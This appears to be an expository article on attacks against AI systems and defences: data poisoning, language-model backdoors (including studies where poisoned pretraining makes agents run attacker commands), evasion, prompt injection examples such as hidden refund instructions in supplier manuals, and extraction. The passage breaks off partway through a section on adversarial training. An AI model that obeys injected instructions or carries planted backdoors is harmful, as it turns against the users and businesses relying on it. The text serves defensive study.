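# Reducing the exposure of AI systems to attack: data checks, model design, security controls and governance

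## How AI systems are attacked and what it means to reduce exposure

An AI system is software built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns that a computer found in data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, as in conventional software. Banks use AI systems to flag suspicious payments, and many kinds of companies now use language models, which read and produce text, to answer customers or search their files. Anyone who could profit from a wrong answer, a leaked record or a copied model has a reason to attack these systems.

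Researchers call the study of attacks on the learned part of these systems adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and catalogued as AI 100-2, sets out the current taxonomy of these attacks. It separates predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to an input, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each category, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unusable, make it give wrong results, obtain private information or, with generative models, get past the owner's restrictions on use.

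Two invented systems illustrate the attacks. The first is a fraud-detection classifier run by a payments company. The model scores each card payment using details such as the amount, the merchant and the device, and the company blocks payments that score above a threshold. Every month it retrains the model on recent payments, counting as fraud those that cardholders disputed.

A retailer runs a customer-support assistant. When a customer writes in, the software looks up relevant company documents, gives them to a language model along with the customer's message, and sends back the model's reply. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant can also issue refunds through the retailer's payment software, which makes it an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering.

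### What there is to attack

The classifier depends on the record of past payments. The assistant depends on the text its developer used to train the language model, and on the retailer's own documents, which it consults each time it answers a question. Each model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The application is the code that assembles the model's input and acts on its output, by blocking the payment or sending the refund. Both systems also rely on staff accounts, the interfaces through which other programs send requests (APIs), and the cloud services that store the files and run the computation.

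Much of this is outside the organisation's control, particularly with generative AI, where one company often collects the data, another trains the model and a third builds the application. The retailer, for example, probably never saw the text used to train its assistant.

Vassilev and colleagues exclude attacks on the platforms that host AI, which they assign to conventional cybersecurity. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers a wider range of weaknesses, which the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University sorted by origin. A weakness that exists only because of machine learning counts as an AI weakness, one that would exist anyway counts as a software weakness, and some count as both. Poor login procedures are a software weakness, susceptibility to slightly altered inputs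 is an AI weakness, and exposed APIs and misconfigured cloud storage are both. The sorting involves some judgement. For instance, malicious insiders are listed only as an AI weakness, though they also trouble organisations that have no AI.

### The classes of attack

Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from, or the documents it consults, to make it behave as the attacker wants. A fraudster could poison the payments classifier without breaking into anything. He would make hundreds of small purchases with cards he controls, in the pattern he plans to use later, and dispute none of them. The company would label those payments legitimate, and the retrained model would score the pattern as safe. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning because the attacker supplies examples but doesn't control their labels. He could also poison the assistant by slipping a false page into the returns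 policy, which would take effect at the next question, without retraining.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. All the real cases they list involved systems that kept learning from data outsiders sent them. In one, attackers submitted near-duplicates of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, so that its classifiers would mislabel that family.

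A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. In the payments case, the trigger might be an amount ending in 37 cents at one particular merchant. The company's accuracy tests would look normal because hardly any test payments carry the trigger. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input, a combination that no other attack in the literature Vassilev and colleagues reviewed requires.

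In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output, without interfering with the model's training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance it wrote with agencies from ten other countries, gives the example of a music-sharing service that automatically checks uploads for copyright. Someone speeds up a protected song slightly, so that it passes the check but listeners still recognise it.

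How an attacker finds the right change depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full access to the model and can calculate which small alteration moves the score furthest. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read the answers, so they have to search, though recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Criminals often use neither method. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

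Prompt injection is peculiar to language models. It consists of text placed where the model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in a single stream, with no reliable mark separating the two. Databases have suffered from a similar flaw for decades, under the name of SQL injection. A customer who tells the retailer's assistant to ignore its rules and refund an order is attempting direct injection. Indirect injection comes from a third party who controls something that the model will read. A supplier might hide a line in a product manual telling the assistant to refund every order that mentions the product, and the line would take effect when an innocent customer asks about it. (A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get past the restrictions on a model's output.)

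In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to obtain the training data or the model itself. In November 2023 researchers reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever made it emit memorised training text, including personal details, far more often than it normally did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical example of a competitor who queries an insurer's quoting model enough times to build a working replica, and so benefits from the insurer's investment without paying for it. A copied model also makes other attacks easier. A fraudster with a close replica of the payments classifier can test evasion attempts on it in private, with nearly white-box knowledge, before trying them on the real one.

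AI projects rely heavily on outside suppliers for components such as code libraries, plugins and ready-trained models, and an attacker who tampers with one of these reaches everyone who installs it. In July 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security demonstrated this by modifying an open language model to give false information and uploading it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, where anyone could download it. Researchers have also built backdoors that survive further training, so a user who retrains a tampered model does not necessarily remove the tampering.

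Ordinary intrusion requires no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker might steal an employee's password, find a storage folder open to the internet or exploit an unpatched server. An intruder inside the payments company could edit the training records directly or copy the model file, which is quicker than reconstructing the model query by query. One incident may therefore involve several classes of attack.

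### Exposure

Vassilev and colleagues gauge the security of a system by risk, which combines the extent of the threat with the severity of the outcome. Splitting the threat into how many attacks people try and how often they succeed gives a quantity that an organisation can at least attempt to estimate. Exposure is the harm it can expect from attacks over some period:

exposure = attempts × success rate × loss per success

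Suppose the retailer's assistant and the systems around it face 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $20,000. That makes ten successes and an exposure of $200,000 a year. A filter that halves the success rate would alone reduce the exposure to $100,000. A refund limit that cuts the loss per success to $5,000 would alone reduce it to $50,000. Together they would reduce it to $25,000.

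The five kinds of measure act on different factors.

| Measure | Factor it mainly lowers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Checking data and tracing where it came from | Success rate of poisoning, backdoors and tampered models | The payments company examines new training records before each monthly retraining |
| Hardening the model | Success rate of evasion, prompt injection and extraction | The assistant's developer trains it to disregard instructions inside documents |
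| Limiting what the system may do | Loss per success | A member of staff approves any refund above $100 |
| Conventional security | Success rate of intrusion; also attempts, when fewer systems face the internet, and loss, through backups | Staff need a physical security key to reach the training data |
| Governance | All three, indirectly | A manager keeps a list of AI systems, retires unused ones and rehearses the response to an incident |

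Unlike the other measures, governance reduces exposure only indirectly, by leading people to adopt one of those measures or to respond faster when an attack gets through.

This simple formula uses averages, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each type of attack. Suppose that 900 of the retailer's 1,000 attempts are prompt injections and the other 100 are attempts to break in with stolen passwords. Eight of the injections succeed, costing $5,000 each, and two of the break-in attempts succeed, costing $80,000 each. The totals are still ten successes and $200,000, but a perfect defence against prompt injection would now remove only $40,000 of the loss. The value of a measure depends on where the attacks enter, which can't be determined from the success rate for one class of attack.

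The factors also depend on how attackers behave. If failed attempts carry no penalty and each try is independent, a person who tries 100 times at a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A better defence may persuade some attackers to give up, which also lowers the number of attempts, or it may send them to a weaker part of the same organisation. Expected harm is the same for ten losses of $20,000 every year as for a single loss of $2 million once a decade, but a small firm might survive only the smaller losses. Defences cost money too, and a filter that saves $100,000 a year is not worth buying if its fees and the business lost by turning away honest customers cost more than that.

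### What counts as evidence

Few organisations know any of the three numbers with confidence, so claims that a measure reduces exposure rest on evidence that varies considerably in quality. The kinds of evidence below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest for judging such claims.

Expert guidance is the easiest kind of evidence to find. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends phishing-resistant login because unauthorised access could lead to poisoning or model theft. It also recommends backups, because an organisation with a clean copy of its training data can retrain after a poisoning attack. These are sensible explanations of how each measure helps, from people who handle incidents for a living. But the guidance includes no measurements of how much each measure reduces exposure, so it is of little help in choosing between two sensible ones.

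Surveys provide figures, but their accuracy depends on what respondents know. Researchers working for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology interviewed five organisations in insurance, banking and media, and found that some were unaware that AI was in use in their operations. Such an organisation would honestly answer "no" if asked whether its AI had been attacked. The researchers also acknowledge that their choice of interviewees may have skewed the findings.

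In a laboratory test, researchers attack a system under controlled conditions and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Researchers can use the rate to compare a defended model with an undefended one on the same attacks. But the rate holds only for the attacks they tried, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones. An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence, is therefore a more informative test. Laboratory tests also cover only the middle factor of the formula. Criminals choose their own methods and number of attempts, so a 1% success rate in the laboratory need not mean 1% in the field.

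A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit, including one nobody has tried, can change the output. For a classifier f and an input x, the guarantee is typically that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size at most r. The payments company could then be sure that no alteration of size r or less would get a particular blocked payment through. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or an intruder who replaces the model file. Such proofs are also scarce. Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind on which modern cryptography often relies, and that most defences stay in use because they seem to work. Some proofs establish weaknesses instead, such as one showing that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will bring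 the behaviour out.

Incident data describe attacks that people carried out and the losses that followed. Ranking them above proofs is debatable, since a proof is far more certain about the little it covers, but only incident data show which routes attackers take and how much damage a successful attack does. The records tend to be incomplete. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me, which several US states used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or deepfakes, but this figure doesn't show how many succeeded. Prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. That is the loss from one case, so it can't be combined with the number of attempts to estimate total losses. Attacks that no one noticed leave no record, and the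 23 case studies collected for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology mix real attacks with researchers' demonstrations because real ones were hard to find.

The strongest evidence of a security control's effect would come from comparing organisations that differ in that control and little else. For example, a company with fifty branches could introduce security keys in a random half of them and count the break-ins in both halves over the following year. Without random assignment, such comparisons easily mislead. Large banks have more controls than small shops, but they also attract more attacks and employ more people to notice them, so a simple count of break-ins could make the controls look harmful.

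## The case for checking and tracing data

Anyone who can change the data a model learns from can change how the model behaves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) addresses this risk in *AI Data Security* (2025), published with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* says that an organisation must rule out tampering at every stage of an AI system's life, from collecting the data to running the finished system, and must keep malicious content out. New data and user feedback need the same protection as the original training set. This matters to the payments company because it retrains its model every month on payments that outsiders made.

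The best argument for starting with the data is that a company can reject a bad record with almost no effort before training. After training, the record has influenced many of the model's weights at once, so the company can't simply remove its effects. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that undoing the damage may mean retraining the model from scratch.

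The agencies recommend ten practices.

| Practice | What it involves | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Recording where data came from and its path through the system | Integrity |
| Verify data in storage and transit | Comparing digital fingerprints of the files | Integrity |
| Sign trusted revisions | Whoever changes a dataset signs the new version | Integrity |
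| Use trusted infrastructure | Networks that verify every request, and isolated processing | Both |
| Classify data and control access | Stricter limits on more sensitive data | Both |
| Encrypt data | Standard strong encryption, in storage and in transit | Secrecy |
| Store data securely | Certified storage devices | Secrecy |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Masking personal details, adding noise, training without pooling data | Secrecy |
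| Delete data securely | Wiping drives before reuse | Secrecy |
| Reassess risks regularly | Repeated reviews against a standard framework | Both |

Most of the ten items would fit in any guide to protecting confidential files, though the agencies don't sort them by purpose and some could be classified either way. Keeping data secret does little to prevent poisoning. The fraudster who poisons the payments classifier with his own purchases, for example, doesn't need to read the training set.

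To counter poisoning specifically, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise removing statistical outliers, cleaning the data again before every training run, combining several models by vote, and adding clean data to outnumber the bad. An organisation that buys a dataset or a ready-trained model should ask the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised data, though the certificate can't cover a compromise the supplier hasn't discovered.

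### Quality and integrity

Data quality means that records are accurate, complete and consistent, while data integrity means that no adversary has altered them. The NSA and its partners use a wider definition of integrity, borrowed from the US intelligence community, which also covers provenance, lineage and "conformance with all business rules". Conformance with business rules is close to data quality, and an organisation that confuses quality with integrity may believe that its quality checks protect it from attackers.

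Suppose the payments company checks each month's records before retraining. The software rejects negative amounts, dates in the future, missing merchant codes and payments that appear twice. One month it finds that a shop's till has been reporting cents as dollars, and the company corrects 3,000 records.

The same month's data contains 400 purchases by the fraudster, and all 400 records pass the checks. Each has a real card number, a valid merchant code, a plausible amount and the correct time. He disputed none of the purchases, so the label "legitimate" follows the company's own rule.

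Nobody has altered these records either. A fingerprint the company took when the payments arrived would still match a year later. The problem is their origin, because one person controlled all 400 cards. The company might notice that the cards were all new that month, or that the orders came from three devices, but only if it kept that information and compared the records. Protecting integrity therefore requires checking both whether anyone changed the data after it arrived and who supplied it.

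Graf and colleagues tested how well quality filters separate planted text from ordinary text. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many language-model developers use, and replaced real reader comments with planted ones. Then they ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. These filters remove pages that are repetitive, not in English or poorly written. They let through 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with natural comments, so they rejected both kinds at nearly the same rate. The filters score whole documents, and the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words.

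The agencies also suggest using the speed of a change in a model's performance to tell an attack from drift, the natural change in data over time. A slow change is probably due to drift, whereas an abrupt one suggests an attack. This would help against a clumsy attacker, but a patient one could avoid an abrupt change by spreading his 400 purchases over a year.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

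A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The payments company could use hashes to keep a signed record of its training data.

1. Each night, software computes the hash of the day's payment file.
2. The software signs the hash with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't produce one.
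3. It adds an entry to a ledger, giving the hash, the source, the date, the signer and the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the entry after it.
4. When an analyst corrects or reformats records, she adds the result as a new entry under her own signature and leaves the original in place.
5. Before each retraining, the software recomputes every hash and checks every signature. If one fails, the company stops the run and audits the database, as the agencies recommend.

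An intruder who can overwrite the payment file can probably overwrite a hash stored beside it, but he would need the private key to forge a signature. Developers can sign model files in the same way. An insider who holds a valid key can still sign bad data, although the ledger will then show whose key it was.

A ledger also helps after an attack. If the company learns in June that one merchant has been sending false records since March, it can find the affected batches, see which monthly models were trained on them and retrain without them. Without a ledger, it might have to throw away everything since March.

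A valid signature doesn't make the data true. The agencies concede this about content credentials, which are signed details of origin that a creator can attach to a photograph or video. It also applies to the payments ledger, because the company would have signed all 400 of the fraudster's purchases.

Hashing works best where someone has inspected a fixed original. Large image datasets such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M are lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. The curators examine the pictures when they compile the list, but users download them later, after some of the website addresses have expired. Anyone can buy an expired address and put a different picture there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, citing a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, reports that an attacker could often buy enough addresses to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 in the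 case of COYO-700M. Curators can prevent this attack by publishing a hash of every picture so that users can discard any download that doesn't match, though users will also lose pictures that their owners changed innocently.

The same investigation estimated that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The site publishes copies of itself twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a page is copied and rely on volunteers not correcting it in time. Copying pages in a random order, or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them, would make the attack harder to time. Both defences depend on reviewers recognising malicious edits.

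Most training text comes from general web crawls rather than curated lists or encyclopaedias. A crawl has no inspected original to compare with, and legitimate pages change all the time. The agencies suggest checking for consensus instead, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. They advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it. They describe filtering at web scale as a best effort and say that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for it.

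Research since 2023 has made the open web look like the larger problem. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues looked at comment sections, which exist on all sorts of sites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. The software that extracts plain text preserved 71.9% of the comments they planted, and 5.5% of those pages survived the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

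0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comments. Automated posting could do this, but real websites may block it, and the estimate comes from simulated comments and a single set of filters. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they are useless to an attacker because the crawler's plain text doesn't include them.

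Graf and colleagues propose countermeasures that mostly concern where data comes from. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive crawls to find newly added text.

### Filtering out the outliers

Where provenance is missing, an organisation can still look for records that don't resemble the rest. The payments company would turn each payment into a list of numbers, such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the cardholder's home, scale them so that they are comparable, and find the average of all payments labelled legitimate. It would then measure each payment's distance from that average, discard those beyond some limit r, and train on the rest. If a fraudster planted a hundred $40,000 purchases labelled legitimate, this check would probably remove them all.

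An attacker who knows about the filter can keep poisoned records just inside its limit. If these records make up a share ε of the data and all lie at distance r from the average in the same direction, they shift the average by ε × r. With many features, the limit has to be large. For 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, squared distances add up, so a typical honest payment lies about √100 = 10 from the average. A limit much below 10 would discard most honest payments. Poisoned records making up 3% of the data could then shift the average by 0.3 standard deviations in any direction the attacker chose, without being further out than a typical honest payment. With a single feature and a limit of 2, the shift would be only 0.06 standard deviations.

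Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 that attackers can defeat filters that discard extreme records by planning around them. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) cites their work when noting that data with many features is hard to defend against adaptive poisoning. In the paper's own theory, such filters also lose useful information, because some of the most informative honest records are extreme. Capping extreme values instead of discarding the records is gentler, but lowering the cap to restrict the attacker still loses information.

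Their trade-off is easy to sketch, leaving out constants. Let the share of honest values above u be u⁻ᵠ, where a smaller q means more extreme values. Capping at τ shifts the honest average by about τ^(1−q), while poison sitting at the cap shifts it by ετ. The two balance when τ = ε^(−1/q), and each shift is then ε^(1−1/q). Near a model's best setting the extra error grows with the square of the shift, so it grows as

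ε^(2−2/q)

For q = 2, the extra error is proportional to ε, the amount of poison, so halving the poison halves the damage. If honest data had no extreme values, halving the poison would typically cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues derive the exponent of ε for a simplified regression model with plentiful data, and they study general loss of accuracy, not backdoors. People who screen payments face the same dilemma, because an outlier filter is likely to discard a genuine $9,000 purchase.

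### Partition and vote

Another approach is to assume that some poison will get in and limit how much each record can affect the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many models that share no records. To use this method, the payments company would compute a number from the contents of each record and use it to assign the record to one of 250 groups. It would then train a separate model on each group. All 250 models would classify each new payment, and the company would use the majority classification.

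The guarantee follows from the fact that an inserted record enters only one group, so it can change only one model and one vote. Suppose that 170 models vote to block a payment and 80 vote to allow it. The attacker inserts m records into the training data. In the worst case each record lands in a different group and turns a "block" into an "allow", which leaves 170 − m votes against 80 + m. The payment stays blocked as long as

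170 − m > 80 + m, which means m < 45

So 44 inserted records cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. With 45 the vote could be tied at 125 each, and the result would depend on the tie-break. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number. Writing n₁ for the winner's votes and n₂ for the runner-up's, their certificate is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here that gives ⌊89/2⌋ = 44 in the bad case and ⌊90/2⌋ = 45 in the good one.

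The proof requires that a record's group depend on that record alone, so that adding one payment never moves another to a different group. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the records and fixing the random numbers used in training. Inserting or deleting a record counts as one change. Altering a record counts as two, since the old version leaves one group and the new version may join another, so the 44 insertions correspond to 22 alterations.

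The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images provably withstood.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
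| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

A model can learn to recognise digits from a few dozen examples, but photographs take more, and with 1,000 models the vote on CIFAR-10 was right less than half the time. A vote of 170 to 80 is a wide margin for the 250-model row, where the votes on half of the test images withstood no more than five changes.

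Results are much better against an attacker who can only change labels, because all the models can then learn from the full set of unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02%, and the predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. But the payments fraudster adds whole records, so this version wouldn't stop him.

The ordinary version wouldn't guarantee much against his 400 purchases either. Once an attack exceeds the certificate, the proof no longer rules out its success, though the records would still have to spread across the groups and change the votes. Fraud is also rare, and a company with 5,000 known cases would have only 20 for each of its 250 models to learn from.

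Later work improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a more careful way of reusing each record in several models, which yields larger certificates. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. Progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the attacker's trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

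The agencies' advice to combine several models rests on the same reasoning, but they don't specify that the models must learn from separate data. If all 250 models learned from the same poisoned records, they could all make the same mistake. A company can probably afford to run 250 small fraud classifiers on each payment, but running 250 language models for every word of a reply may be too expensive.

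### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The study, published in October 2025 by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest test up to then of whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Until recently, researchers usually measured poison that way, which gave developers some reason to think that large training sets protected their language models. As a corpus grows, a fixed percentage of it soon becomes more text than an attacker could plausibly write.

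The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each poisoned document began with a passage from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They hoped to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

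The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is a score for how unpredictable text is, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 did not reliably work at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The pattern held in two other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000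 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This casts doubt on the agencies' advice, given five months earlier, to outnumber poisoned samples with clean ones until the model "forgets" them. Mixing in more clean data did not help in these experiments. Continued training on clean data after the poisoning weakened the German backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

The finding also changes what a filter has to achieve. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs to submit 2,500. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs to submit 25,000. A filter therefore forces a larger campaign, which is easier to notice, but the number of documents needed does not grow with the size of the corpus, contrary to what developers had assumed.

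The figure of 250 has limits. Anthropic says in its own summary that the result covers only simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The figure also does not apply directly to the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than a 37-word comment. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

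Buyers of a finished model most need to know whether poison survives later training, and the results so far conflict. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than small ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost eliminated simple triggers from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but triggers planted by more elaborate methods survived better.

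Hu, Hu and colleagues obtained a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the largest agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a strange string of characters hidden in the material the agent was given, the figure was 10.5%. Both figures rose with model size, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

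Part of the difference may come from how the attackers wrote the poison. Hu and colleagues had much more success with documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software update, than with sample conversations showing the agent obeying it. With the file-path trigger, sample conversations had a success rate of only 3.2%. The documents that state the rule as a fact read like normal technical writing, so a filter has little to detect. Testing the finished model on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones.

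Hu and colleagues also tested much less poison, with the strange string as the trigger. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the earlier figure of 250, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of test requests, again counting a request if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. A comparable run with 0.1% poison reached 20%. So a few hundred documents can make a raw model produce gibberish when it sees the trigger, but nobody has shown that they can reliably make a finished agent do something dangerous. The models in all these experiments are also small by current standards, and the conflicting trends make it hard to say what would happen in larger ones.

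Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the origin of training text as part of an agent's security. They also think that checking an agent's actions before it carries them out is the more practical defence, since nobody can guarantee clean data.

### Documents that an assistant consults

Poisoning an assistant's documents can be much easier than poisoning its training data. Suppose the retailer's assistant draws on 3,000 documents and consults the five that best match each question. An attacker who wants to change its answer about returns needs only one false page that ranks among those five. The other 2,995 documents don't dilute the false page's effect, because the assistant doesn't consult them for that question. Quality checks are unlikely to help, because a false returns policy can be as well written and complete as the real one.

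The defenders reply that the retailer, unlike a company that trains on the web, decides who can write to this collection. Researchers have planted backdoors through an agent's stored memory and its document collection, but Hu and colleagues note that such attacks assume access that ordinary web users don't have. The retailer can let only four named employees edit its returns policy, require a second person to approve every change, and have each author sign the new version. It can also log which documents the assistant used for each answer, so that staff can trace a customer's complaint to the false page and repair the assistant at once by restoring the previous version.

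This seems the most convincing use of provenance, since there are few writers and the retailer knows them. But the argument rests on reasoning about access, and the agencies give no measurements of how much such restrictions reduce poisoning. An attacker with a stolen password would also have the same rights as its owner.

The reply is weaker when documents are added to the collection automatically. Many useful documents come from outside the retailer, such as supplier manuals, product reviews and old customer emails. If the retailer adds incoming email automatically, anyone who has its address can put text into the collection the assistant uses. The retailer could keep outside text in a separate collection and have the assistant answer questions about refunds only from pages written by its own staff. The assistant would still need suppliers' manuals to explain how products work, so the retailer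 would also be relying on each supplier's honesty and security.

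## The case for designing predictive models that resist altered inputs and leakage

Checking the training data does not protect against evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. Suppose a fraudster with a stolen card wants to buy a $900 phone, but the payments company's classifier would block the purchase. He picks a slightly cheaper phone, orders it a few hours earlier and collects it from a shop nearer the cardholder's home. These changes bring the fraud score just below the threshold for blocking, and the payment goes through.

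The main reason to address the weakness inside the model is that a purchase altered by a fraudster is still a valid payment. A filter in front of the classifier would have to recognise the alteration, but nothing in the record shows it. If the classifier gave similar payments similar scores, small alterations wouldn't help the fraudster and nobody would need to detect them. Similarly, if a finished model reveals almost nothing about any single training record, it matters less who can query it.

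Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such a model, because many small changes can add up. A simple classifier might measure 500 fields in standard deviations from their averages, multiply each by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and add the results to get a score. If the fraudster can move every field by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 500 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.5. A classifier that used only five fields, each with a weight of 0.5, would give honest payments the same spread of scores if the fields are independent, but the same attack would lower its score by only 0.25. Ordinary training selects for accuracy on past payments, so it doesn't favor the second classifier for being harder to attack.

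### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training supplies that reason. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has changed each input x in the most damaging way allowed:

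min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over the training examples. The payments company might define S as every change that moves each field by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Training would then go as follows.

1. The software takes a batch of past payments with their labels.
2. It moves each payment to a random point within the permitted limits.
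3. It calculates the gradient, which shows for each field whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. It moves every field a small step in the harmful direction and pulls back any field that has passed its limit. It typically repeats this step ten times.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered payments, keeping the original labels. A fraudulent payment is still fraudulent after the change.
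5. It goes on to the next batch and works out new alterations, because the old ones may no longer be the worst for the new weights.

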